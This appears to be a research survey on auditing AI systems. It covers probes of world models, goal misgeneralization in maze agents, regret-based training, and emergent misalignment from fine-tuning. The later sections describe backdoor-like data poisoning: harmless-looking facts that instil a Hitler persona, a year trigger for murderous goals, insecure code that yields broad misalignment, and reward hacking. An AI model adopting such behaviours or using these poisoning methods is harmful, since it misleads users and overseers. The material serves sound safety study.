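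Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and formulas this odd mostly indicate that no simple law fits the network's predictions, so they should not be read as the network's beliefs. A network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses did no better, so the failure wasn't caused by planets being so much lighter than their suns.

### Boards with the same legal moves

In their Othello experiments, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games, and its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. On the probe, it had an R-IB of 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62. A transformer of the same design without pretraining had an R-IB of 0.71 and a D-IB of 0.84, so learning to predict moves had made the network worse at telling boards apart.

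Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and a network that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need to distinguish them. To test this explanation, the researchers calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for the first group and 0.63 for the second. D-IB was lower for the first group in all five network designs. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, even the incorrect reconstructions often had the right set of legal moves.

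An agent built on such a network may misjudge any goal that depends on the ignored differences. For example, if its goal is to hold the edge squares and it treats two boards as the same because their legal moves match, it may be wrong about which one achieves the goal. Networks with better probe results tended to learn new tasks about the board more accurately, including one about edge squares, but the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 and came from only a few network designs.

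### A different set-up gives a different world model

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit failure to choices in the training set-up. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins, and each bin started with a random code. The network therefore had to learn from data that neighbouring bins are close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors.

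What the network learned then depended on how much history it could see. Predicting motion with Newton's law requires only the current position and velocity, which can be worked out from two successive positions. When the network saw only two positions, a linear formula could predict the gravitational force from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.999. When it saw 100, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but the R² for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse rose from about 0.9 to 0.998. Given a long history, the network seemed to do what Johannes Kepler did, fitting an ellipse and continuing along it.

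The ellipse-fitting networks also predicted orbits more accurately, because a long history averages out noise. A developer who chose by prediction error would have picked a network without the force law. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would generalize better to situations unlike its training data.

Their result is weaker evidence than it appears. Every simulated planet orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to infer a mass, and the force per unit of planetary mass depended only on position. The team also read quantities off the network's internal activity but did not run the inductive bias probe, which matters because a network can encode the force without using it when it learns a new task.

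### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A theorem about agents appears to contradict the orbit result. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that someone who can query the agent can recover it. The theorem makes these assumptions:

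- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always observes the current state.
- The agent accepts goals made of ordered subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then start the dishwasher", and either-or combinations of them. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.
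- The agent doesn't choose at random, and for every goal up to depth n its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let P̂ be the estimate recovered from the agent. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The bound shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. The proof includes the recovery procedure. To estimate P, the auditor offers the agent an either-or goal about N future attempts at action a in state s:

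1. Under the first option, the agent must begin with action a, and it succeeds if at most k of the N attempts lead to s′.
2. Under the second, it must begin with a different action b, and it succeeds if more than k attempts lead to s′.
3. The auditor records which action the agent takes first, then raises k until the agent switches from the second option to the first. If it switches at k*, the estimate is k*/N.

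Suppose P is 0.3 and N is 100. At k = 29, the first option has a 46% chance of success, so a perfect agent chooses the second. At k = 30, the first option has a 55% chance, so the agent switches and the estimate is 0.30. An agent with a failure rate of 20% may switch at 29, 30 or 31. These goals have depth 2N + 1 = 201, and at that depth the general bound limits the error to at most 0.051. The auditor needs only the agent's first action each time and doesn't have to wait for the 100 attempts.

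Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes does not happen. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) later proved a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate. The agents in the experiment already planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment tests the recovery procedure. The claim that other kinds of agent must also learn such a model rests on the proof.

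The theorem applies only if the agent's goals take several steps. An agent can be perfect at goals about the next state without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is best, and every action might have the same effects. A single goal also isn't generally enough. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves that in some environments with four or more states, an agent's estimates of how much future reward each action will bring for one goal don't determine the transition probabilities, even if the estimates cover every possible policy. The theorem therefore guarantees very little about an agent that trained only to get the coin.

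One variation on the theorem is especially useful for an auditor. If the agent is competent by the standards of its own world model, which may be wrong, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound.

### Why the two results do not conflict

The theorem concerns transitions that the agent's goals exercise, while the probe tests structure that good prediction leaves undetermined. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the theorem's scope precise by certifying one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals whose best possible success depends only on one transition, one can accurately infer that transition's probability from its choices. If it does badly, there is a wrong world model under which the same behaviour would count as competent. In a maze with 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door at certified transitions, but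 often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch a pen and write on paper at uncertified ones. Certification requires a good independent estimate of each transition probability, so it suits environments with a simulator or extensive records.

An agent's knowledge may also lie outside the component that engineers call its world model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider took agents that had learned from camera images, removed the parts that choose actions and estimate reward, and planned with the dynamics model alone. Performance dropped sharply on two of three simple control tasks. This result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns information recovered from the agent's policy as a whole.

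The orbit network also differs from the theorem's agents in that it never observed masses or forces. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments with hidden states. But the goals in this proof are about the hidden states, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals are about observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the hidden world. The orbit network was in a similar position, because its training scored only predictions of visible positions.

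Prediction can identify hidden states under stronger conditions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) proves that a network with the lowest possible prediction loss recovers the hidden state, apart from a rotation or reflection of its coordinates. One condition is that the true state variables are easier to predict than any nonlinear combination of them. The result extends to the whole environment only if the data also cover all combinations of states and actions. An auditor worried about new situations usually can't assume such coverage.

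### A vial in a freezer

A hypothetical robot looks after a vial of vaccine in a freezer and sees only a thermometer that reads "cold" or "warm". It can run the freezer, switch it off or replace the vial with a fresh, cold one. Switching the freezer off makes the next reading warm, and the other two actions make it cold.

Two world models predict these readings perfectly. Model A has two hidden states: cold and usable, and warm and unusable. Model B has three: cold and usable, warm and spoiled, and cold but spoiled. In Model B, a vial that has warmed up stays spoiled until the robot replaces it.

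| What the robot has done | Current reading in both models | Vial in Model A | Vial in Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the freezer running | Cold | Usable | Usable |
| Switched it off | Warm | Unusable | Spoiled |
| Switched it off, then on again | Cold | Usable | Spoiled |
| Switched it off, then replaced the vial | Cold | Usable | Usable |

The robot's goal is to deliver a usable vial. In training, no vial warmed and cooled again before delivery, so both models also fit every reward. Then a power cut warms the freezer. A robot with Model A runs the freezer again and delivers the same vial, while a robot with Model B replaces the vial before delivery. In Model A, "usable" refers to the vial's present temperature, and in Model B it refers to what has happened to the vial. No sequence of thermometer readings could establish which model is right.

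Goals about the thermometer would not expose the difference either, because both robots would be equally good at producing any series of readings, and the recovery procedure would return the same probabilities for both. To expose it, a goal has to mention the vial's condition. Suppose Model B is correct, and the auditor offers a choice between refreezing a warmed vial to make it usable and refreezing one to leave it spoiled, each starting with a different action. The robot with Model A picks the first option, which can't succeed, so it is not competent in the theorem's original sense. Under the variation, however, its choice shows that its model predicts that refreezing will restore the vial.

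*Math for AI safety* (2026) asks whether two models that predict identically must have internal variables that we can translate into each other. In this example, translation works in only one direction. The state in Model B determines the state in Model A, but Model A has no state for "cold but spoiled".

### What the probe can miss

The probe tests only the candidates the auditor has thought of, which Vafa and colleagues list as a limitation. The freezer example shows how serious this can be. Suppose two networks predict the thermometer perfectly, but one groups histories as Model A does and the other as Model B does. Suppose also that each fine-tuning dataset includes examples of every state, that each network fits the labels as well as its grouping allows, and that the three states in Model B are equally common among the test inputs.

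| Network's own grouping | Result when the candidate is A | Result when the candidate is B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | R-IB 1, D-IB 1 | R-IB 1, D-IB 0.67 |
| Model B | R-IB 1, D-IB 1 | R-IB 1, D-IB 1 |

If the candidate is Model B, the network that follows Model A has to give both kinds of cold vial the same label, so it fails to distinguish one of the three pairs of states and its D-IB is two thirds. If the candidate is Model A, the datasets themselves give both kinds of cold vial the same label, and the network that follows Model B learns this easily. An auditor who considered only Model A would therefore give both networks a perfect score and miss that they treat refrozen vials differently.

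A perfect result therefore shows that a network can use the candidate's states, but the network may also make finer distinctions. A poor result rules out the candidate without identifying what the network uses instead. Auditors can reduce the problem by testing several candidates, including some that split states and some that merge them, as Vafa and colleagues did with legal moves, but they still have to invent each candidate.

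The probe also doesn't test what the states mean. It records only whether two inputs share a state, so a network that swapped "usable" and "spoiled" would get the same result as one that had them right. Vafa and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the result doesn't depend on how a network encodes its states. But an auditor who wants to know what a goal refers to also needs a test in which the robot has to act on the difference between usable and spoiled.

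Results also depend on how much fine-tuning data the auditor uses. With 10 examples per dataset, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500, its R-IB was 0.58 and its D-IB was 0.85. An auditor should fix the number of examples in advance and compare networks only under the same settings. An untrained network of the same design is a useful baseline because it is also biased toward some functions.

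The choice of test inputs can make a network look better than it is. Two random Othello games rarely reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network that only tracked which squares had been played would seem to recognize boards. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested only openings made of the same moves in different orders. The played squares are the same in all of these openings, so tracking them isn't enough to distinguish one board from another.

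Finally, the probe measures how a network extrapolates after further training, but many deployed agents keep their parameters fixed. An agent with a low result may still use the hidden state in its present decisions, because fine-tuning may fail to draw on it. When fine-tuning is impossible, an auditor can put the examples in a language model's prompt instead. Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of this on three language models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models mostly predicted the other forces poorly, although their training text would have included Newton's law.

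## Predict which goal a reinforcement-learning agent carries into new environments

An accurate world model helps an agent reach its goal but doesn't determine the goal. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's goal from the objects it has trained on, and tested it against their maze agents' choices.

### Two objects in a maze

Every maze is an 8 × 8 grid in which each cell is a wall with probability 0.2. The agent sees the maze as a small colour image. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it, up to a limit of 200 steps. The goal is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring, so there are 12 possible goals.

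Each training stage lasts 3 million steps and has one goal. The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 goals. They then trained copies of each agent for a second stage, each copy on one of the eight red or black goals, which brought the total to 12 + 12 × 8 = 108 agents. For the predictive model, they added agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, which brought the total to 298.

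The researchers then tested each trained agent on pairs of objects, using 100 mazes per pair. The tests added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond), for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

To test whether the agents chose consistently, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent picks one object over the other. Such scores cannot represent a circular preference, such as crosses over rings, rings over pluses and pluses over crosses. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted its favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences between objects they had never had to compare in training.

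Shape generally influenced those preferences more than colour did, but there were exceptions. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, whereas one trained on red diamonds responded more to the colour than to the shape. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage mostly strengthened that feature. For example, an agent that learned to reach a red object of another shape before training on red crosses came to value red more but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

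Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light. Blocking makes the order of training matter, because whichever shape comes first gets more of the credit. Brown and Young found strong order effects when the two goals shared a feature and none when they did not.

### Latent policy gradients

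Brown and Young's predictive method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million parameters of a real agent with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. A list φ describes each object, with a 1 for every feature it has and a 0 for each of the others. The agent's value for the object is

v = φ · Sw

S is a 10 × 10 table of numbers, the same for every agent. Multiplying it by w gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value v is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. If the maze contains only the goal, the simulated agent reaches it with probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v). With two objects a and b, it reaches a first with probability e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

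Simulated training changes w step by step to increase

J = p + τ h(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is entropy, which is highest when p is one half, and τ sets its weight. Without the entropy term, training would raise the goal's value forever, because p can always get a little closer to 1. With it, the slope of J with respect to p is 1 + τ ln((1 − p)/p), which equals 1 − τv. Applying the chain rule gives the update direction:

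∇J = (1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

Everything before Sᵀφ is a single number, so training on one goal moves w back or forth along a single line. It stops when v reaches 1/τ. The total change is then

w_new = w + [(1/τ − v) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ

Geometrically, the settings of w that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a flat surface in ten-dimensional space, and training moves w to the nearest point on it. A second goal has its own surface, and the second stage moves w from where the first stage left it to the nearest point on that surface. The second stage doesn't change anything the first stage taught that doesn't affect the second goal's value. Training on the two goals in either order ends at the same point if the surfaces meet at right angles, but generally at different points otherwise.

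The researchers fitted S, τ and a common starting value for w to the measured choices of all the agents, 57 numbers in total. The fitted τ was 0.698, so a goal's value settles at 1/0.698 = 1.43. At that value, the simulated agent reaches a lone goal 81% of the time.

### A two-stage example by hand

Suppose an agent trains on red diamonds and then on red crosses. The calculation needs only the product SSᵀ, which measures how much training on one feature changes the value of another. These are the fitted entries for the three features involved:

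| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.414 | 0.352 |
| Cross | −0.414 | 8.882 | −0.792 |
| Diamond | 0.352 | −0.792 | 3.500 |

The fitted starting point gives red a value of −1.11, crosses −0.27 and diamonds −0.65.

1. A red diamond starts at −1.11 − 0.65 = −1.76, which is 3.19 below the target of 1.43. Adding the red and diamond columns gives the proportions in which training changes the features: 4.868 for red, −1.206 for crosses and 3.852 for diamonds. The goal's own two features add up to 8.720, so each number is multiplied by 3.19 / 8.720 = 0.366. Red rises by 1.78 to 0.67, diamonds rise by 1.41 to 0.76, and crosses fall by 0.44 to −0.71.
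2. A red cross is now worth 0.67 − 0.71 = −0.04, which is 1.47 below the target. The red and cross columns add up to 4.102 for red, 8.468 for crosses and −0.440 for diamonds, and the multiplier is 1.47 / 12.570 = 0.117. Red rises by 0.48 to 1.15, crosses rise by 0.99 to 0.28, and diamonds fall by 0.05 to 0.71.

An agent that trained only on red crosses would have started 2.82 below the target, and the value of crosses would have risen by 1.90. The model produces blocking because the first stage had already made red valuable, which left less value to assign to crosses in the second stage.

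We can test what the agent carries over by offering it a blue cross and a blue diamond. Blue adds the same amount to both, so only shape affects its choice. The last column includes only episodes in which the agent reaches one of the two.

| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds | Predicted choice of the blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 | 91% |
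| Red diamonds only | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 | 19% |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 39% |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 73% |

The last two agents trained on the same two goals, but the model predicts opposite preferences. Each prefers the shape it encountered first, so someone who looked only at the final training stage would guess both preferences wrong.

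The same arithmetic explains why an earlier goal persists even when it shares no feature with the new one. After training on blue diamonds and then red crosses, the model's value for a blue diamond is still 1.17, down from 1.43. The simulated agent, if offered both objects, would pick the blue diamond in about 43% of the episodes in which it reached either.

In this example, the model wrongly gives red and diamonds about the same value after training on red diamonds, although the real agent clearly favored red.

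### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young scored the predictions with KL divergence, which is 0 for perfect predictions and grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the observed ones. They also tested simplified versions of the model, including one that treats both stages as simultaneous and one that ignores everything before the final stage.

| Model | Fitted and tested on all agents | Tested on held-out training histories | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without worthless objects, tested with them |
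|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Both stages at once | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Final stage only | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The last two columns matter most to an auditor because they test the model on kinds of training absent from the data used to fit it. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training still predicted two-stage agents far better than a baseline of equal probabilities did.

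No model that adds separate values for colour and shape could score below 0.125 on all agents, even if it used different values for each agent. Latent policy gradients therefore covers about 89% of the distance from the score for equal probabilities to that limit. It correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 87.71% of pairs without a near-tie, but in only 79.03% when the researchers excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Part of its success therefore comes from predicting whether an agent will pursue anything.

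Ignoring the order of the training stages made little difference overall, though order had a strong effect in some cases. Order matters mainly when goals share a feature, and most pairs don't. An auditor who knows which goals a system trained on, but not in what order, could therefore predict well on average and still be wrong about the system being audited.

The results come from one network design and one training algorithm, with a single random start for each training history. The preference for shapes probably comes from the networks' convolutional design, since earlier research found the same preference in convolutional image classifiers. Still, the table SSᵀ is an unusually explicit measurement of an inductive bias, because it shows feature by feature how these networks extend a goal to new objects.

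### Training against the worst case

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a training objective for preventing bad goals, which focuses training on the levels where an agent does badly. An agent's regret on a level is the best reward any policy could get there minus the reward the agent gets. Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mixture of levels, while minimax-regret training aims to minimize the agent's largest regret on any level.

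Suppose a mouse in a maze earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each level, and the cheese is in the corner in 99.5% of training levels. One agent always goes to the cheese but is slightly slow, so it earns 0.99 in every level. Another always takes the fastest route to the corner, so it earns 1 when the cheese is there and 0 when it isn't.

| | Cheese-seeker | Corner-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in training | 0.990 | 0.995 |
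| Largest regret on any level | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average reward if 90% of new levels have the cheese elsewhere | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The corner-seeker earns a higher average reward than the cheese-seeker. Even a perfect cheese-seeker would beat it by only 0.005, which an imperfect training method may not detect. Comparing the agents by regret identifies the better one immediately, even if levels with the cheese outside the corner are very rare, because one such level is enough to reveal the corner-seeker's failure.

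This can be proved in general. An agent that sees the whole level could act optimally on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within ε of that, the agent's regret is at most ε on every level, so its average regret is at most ε over any new mixture of the same levels. When the agent can't see everything that matters, even the best policy may have some unavoidable regret, and the bound rises by that amount.

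Choosing the levels with the lowest reward would not work as well. The hardest levels are those where walls seal off the cheese, so every policy earns 0 and the agent has nothing to learn. When the researchers chose levels this way, impossible levels took up about 80% of the training store in most runs, and the agents didn't even learn to solve ordinary levels. An impossible level has no regret, since no policy could have done better.

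### Where regret training worked and where it failed

The researchers tested the idea in three games on a 13 × 13 grid. In the first, the cheese is normally in the corner. In the second, it is normally on a dish, and the rival goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of Langosco and colleagues' game with scarce keys and plentiful chests.

The researchers compared ordinary training with two methods that search for high-regret levels. The simpler one stores levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and trains on them repeatedly. The stronger one also creates similar levels by making small edits to the stored ones. Both methods need an estimate of regret, and a practical one is the highest reward the agent has ever earned on a level minus its current average there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the best possible reward exactly, which is feasible only in games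 this simple.

In the corner game, every regret-based method produced cheese-seekers when 1% of levels had the cheese outside the corner, about a tenth of the share that ordinary training needed. The stronger method with exact regret produced agents that pursued the intended goal in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. In the dish game, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did less to prevent dish-seeking at the lowest shares than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

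The practical estimate failed in the game with keys and chests. When chests are rare, an agent seldom earns a high reward by luck, so its best result so far is a poor measure of the best possible result. The estimate therefore missed much of the regret on the separating levels, and the stronger method chose its levels so badly that it did worse than ordinary training. When training contained no separating levels, the stronger method succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

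Later work suggests these problems get worse with scale. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is infeasible to compute in complex environments because it requires knowing the optimal policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) finds that methods that only store and replay randomly generated levels fail in larger environments, and proposes training a separate system to generate levels instead.

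Another dish experiment tested the effect of a hidden prior. The agent's input was a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of thing. To bias the agent towards the dish without changing the reward, the researchers marked the dish's position in six grids and the cheese's in only one. With one grid for each, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to dish-seeking when separating levels were rare. Adding more dish grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce dish-seekers but had little effect on the regret-based methods. So the inductive bias decided the goal when the evidence against the dish was weak, and mattered much less once training had amplified that evidence.

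### An agent with two goals

The examples so far treat each agent as having one goal, or at least one ranking of objects. That description doesn't fit the agent that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Langosco and colleagues had trained it on mazes with cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner, and occasionally to neither.

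The choice was partly predictable. The researchers took about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to turn one way for the cheese and another for the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner and its straight-line and walking distances from the fork. The straight-line distance from the fork still helped predict the choice after the researchers accounted for walking distance. An agent that cared only about reaching cheese quickly would ignore the straight-line distance, because it has to walk around the walls. This agent seems more attracted to cheese that is closer in a straight line, even when the walk is the same length.

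Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 grids of internal activity halfway through the network tracked the cheese's position. Changing a single number in one of these grids, out of 32,768 at that stage, often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The edit also doesn't show whether these grids represent a goal or only a belief about where the cheese is, since changing either could send the agent to the new place.

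These results affect how to interpret Brown and Young's scores, which average each choice over 100 random mazes. An agent that picks crosses 60% of the time might be choosing almost at random, or it might reliably go to the nearer object, with some preference for crosses. A test that varies the distances could show which.

### More than a tie-breaker

Alexander Turner, who supervised the cheese-maze study, uses it to criticize a common account of how training produces goals, in which training first selects the policies that earn the most reward and inductive bias then breaks ties among them. The account fits an agent trained with the cheese always in the exact corner, because going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward. It fits the 5 × 5 agent less well, because the cheese could be on any open square of the top-right block during training, so going to the block didn't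 maximize reward. If reward took strict priority, Turner argues, training would have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese.

That conclusion is too strong. A policy of heading for the top right and turning towards the cheese once it is close could collect the cheese in every training maze and still miss distant cheese in new ones. Someone who accepts the tie-breaking account can say that this combined policy was among the tied ones and that inductive bias selected it. The agent's behaviour does show that a list of only "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" omits the policy that best describes the agent.

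The grid-world experiments are better evidence for Turner's position. When 1% of levels had the cheese away from the corner, going to the corner earned strictly less reward than going to the cheese, yet ordinary training still produced agents that went to the corner. The dish experiment also supports Turner's position, because a stronger bias towards the dish made ordinary training keep the wrong goal even when some levels penalized it.

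A better account is that reward and inductive bias trade off, as evidence and prior do in Bayes' rule. A strong enough bias can outweigh a small loss of reward, and enough levels that separate the goals can outweigh the bias. An auditor should add combined policies to the list of rivals, along with the conditions under which the agent switches from one part to another. For the cheese agent, the auditor should test with cheese at several distances from the fork, because a test with only nearby cheese would make the agent look as if it seeks only cheese.

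### From mazes to large systems

These studies show that the goal a small agent carries over is neither random nor simply the last one it trained on. Someone who can train hundreds of similar agents can measure how their goals extend to new objects and predict the effect of a new training sequence. Designers can often prevent a wrong goal if they can generate levels that separate it from the intended one and estimate regret well on those levels.

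Several of these conditions fail for large models. Brown and Young knew which features to include in their model because they had designed the objects. No comparable list exists for an assistant whose possible goals include being honest, being agreeable and finishing tasks quickly, and the values of such goals may not be additive. Developers also can't repeat a large model's full training hundreds of times, although they can repeat its later stages, which take less compute.

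Brown and Young studied blocking partly because developers train language models in several stages, some of which aim to shape the model's values. Their maze results don't establish whether blocking happens in that training. If it does, the order of the stages could matter a lot. Suppose an early stage teaches a model to please its users, and a later stage rewards honest answers that users also like. The model could earn most of the later reward by continuing to please users, and learn little about honesty. Developers could test for this by training copies in both orders and comparing them on questions where the honest answer is unwelcome.

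Greater capability wouldn't settle which goal an agent carries into new environments. An earlier proof by Richens and Everitt also infers an accurate world model from capable behaviour, but Friedl and colleagues point out that it takes the agent's goal as given. The proof therefore gives reason to trust a capable agent's world model, but not its goal.

More capable systems might be better at finding situations that separate one goal from another, which would help regret-based training. But the method measures regret with the same reward signal the agent trains on. An agent that always gives the answer its evaluators would approve has a measured regret of zero, so a search for high-regret situations will never find the ones where the evaluators are wrong.

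## Predict how far a fine-tuned behaviour spreads in a language model

A maze agent starts training with random parameters, but a language model has already learned to imitate many kinds of writer before developers fine-tune it. This pretraining acts as a prior for whatever the model learns next. The formula from Korbak and colleagues makes this idea exact for one kind of fine-tuning.

An invented example shows how such a prior can make a narrow behaviour spread. Developers fine-tune a careful assistant on dangerous medical advice. An adviser who is careful about everything would be very unlikely to write these examples, but one who is reckless about everything would be just as likely to write them as one who is reckless only about medicine. If pretraining made the adviser who is reckless about everything 20 times as probable as the other reckless one, the odds stay at 20 to 1 however many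 medical examples the developers add. The fine-tuned model will then usually give reckless advice about car repairs too. To change the odds, the developers would have to add careful advice about something other than medicine.

### Insecure code and old bird names

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a real case of this kind, which Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025. They took a language model already trained to be helpful and harmless and fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on many unrelated subjects. The model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions the team had selected, but in only 6% on 48 questions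 fixed in advance.

In a control experiment, the team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. A prior over characters would explain this, because a teacher who supplies flawed code at a student's request is being helpful, while a programmer who slips it in unasked is probably careless or malicious. However, Nadaf's runs on a 14-billion-parameter model did not reproduce the drop. Misaligned answers made up 1.8% to 5.2% of samples after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

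The effect also occurs with harmless data. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes a later paper by Betley and others, who fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for species of birds. The model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century on other subjects, for instance by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Betley and others call this "weird generalization". The bird names fit both someone writing in the nineteenth century and a modern writer with an odd habit, and the model's prior evidently favoured the nineteenth-century writer.

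In another experiment, the researchers wrote 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but a model fine-tuned on all of them adopted a Hitler persona. The researchers also trained a model on the benevolent goals of the machine in the film *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the murderous goals of the machine in the first film. An auditor who searched either dataset for harmful examples would have found none.

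### Broad and narrow solutions

A common explanation is that the broad lesson is easier to learn. The rule "give reckless advice" should have a shorter description length than "give reckless advice about medicine only", which also has to specify medicine. Researchers can test this by training a network to each solution and comparing how low the training loss gets (the error that training tries to reduce), how far the parameters have to move, and how much the loss rises after a slight change to the parameters. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared broad and narrow solutions in 2026 and, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), found the broad one much easier to achieve on measures of efficiency and stability.

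Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for better-aligned solutions that ordinary training might have missed. They repeatedly fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, varying the schedule that sets the size of the training steps. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss also gave better-aligned answers. On sets of 24 questions, the largest alignment advantage reached 19 points on a 100-point scale. On sets of 200 or more, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4 points, so most of the apparent advantage was probably noise. The search covered one model and one dataset, and nothing in the training encouraged good advice on other subjects. In this search, changing the schedule was not enough to find a narrow solution, but one may still exist.

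Other training methods produce narrower solutions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how behaviour spreads between system prompts, the standing instructions that developers place before a conversation. When they added a penalty for drifting from a reference persona, behaviour that would otherwise have spread stayed largely with the prompt used in training. In reinforcement learning, the same penalty cut reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the test) from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the model still became more accurate. The broad solution is therefore a default that developers can change if they know which behaviour they want to contain.

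### Characters or resemblance

If a model already represents characters, researchers should be able to find them before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a model the same response twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. Any difference in the model's internal activity over the response therefore came from the description. Across four unrelated domains, these differences lay largely along the same few directions, with an overlap of 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions.

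Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But the removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have learned that behaviour without them. The directions also came from a model that developers had already trained as an assistant, so they may not have come from pretraining.

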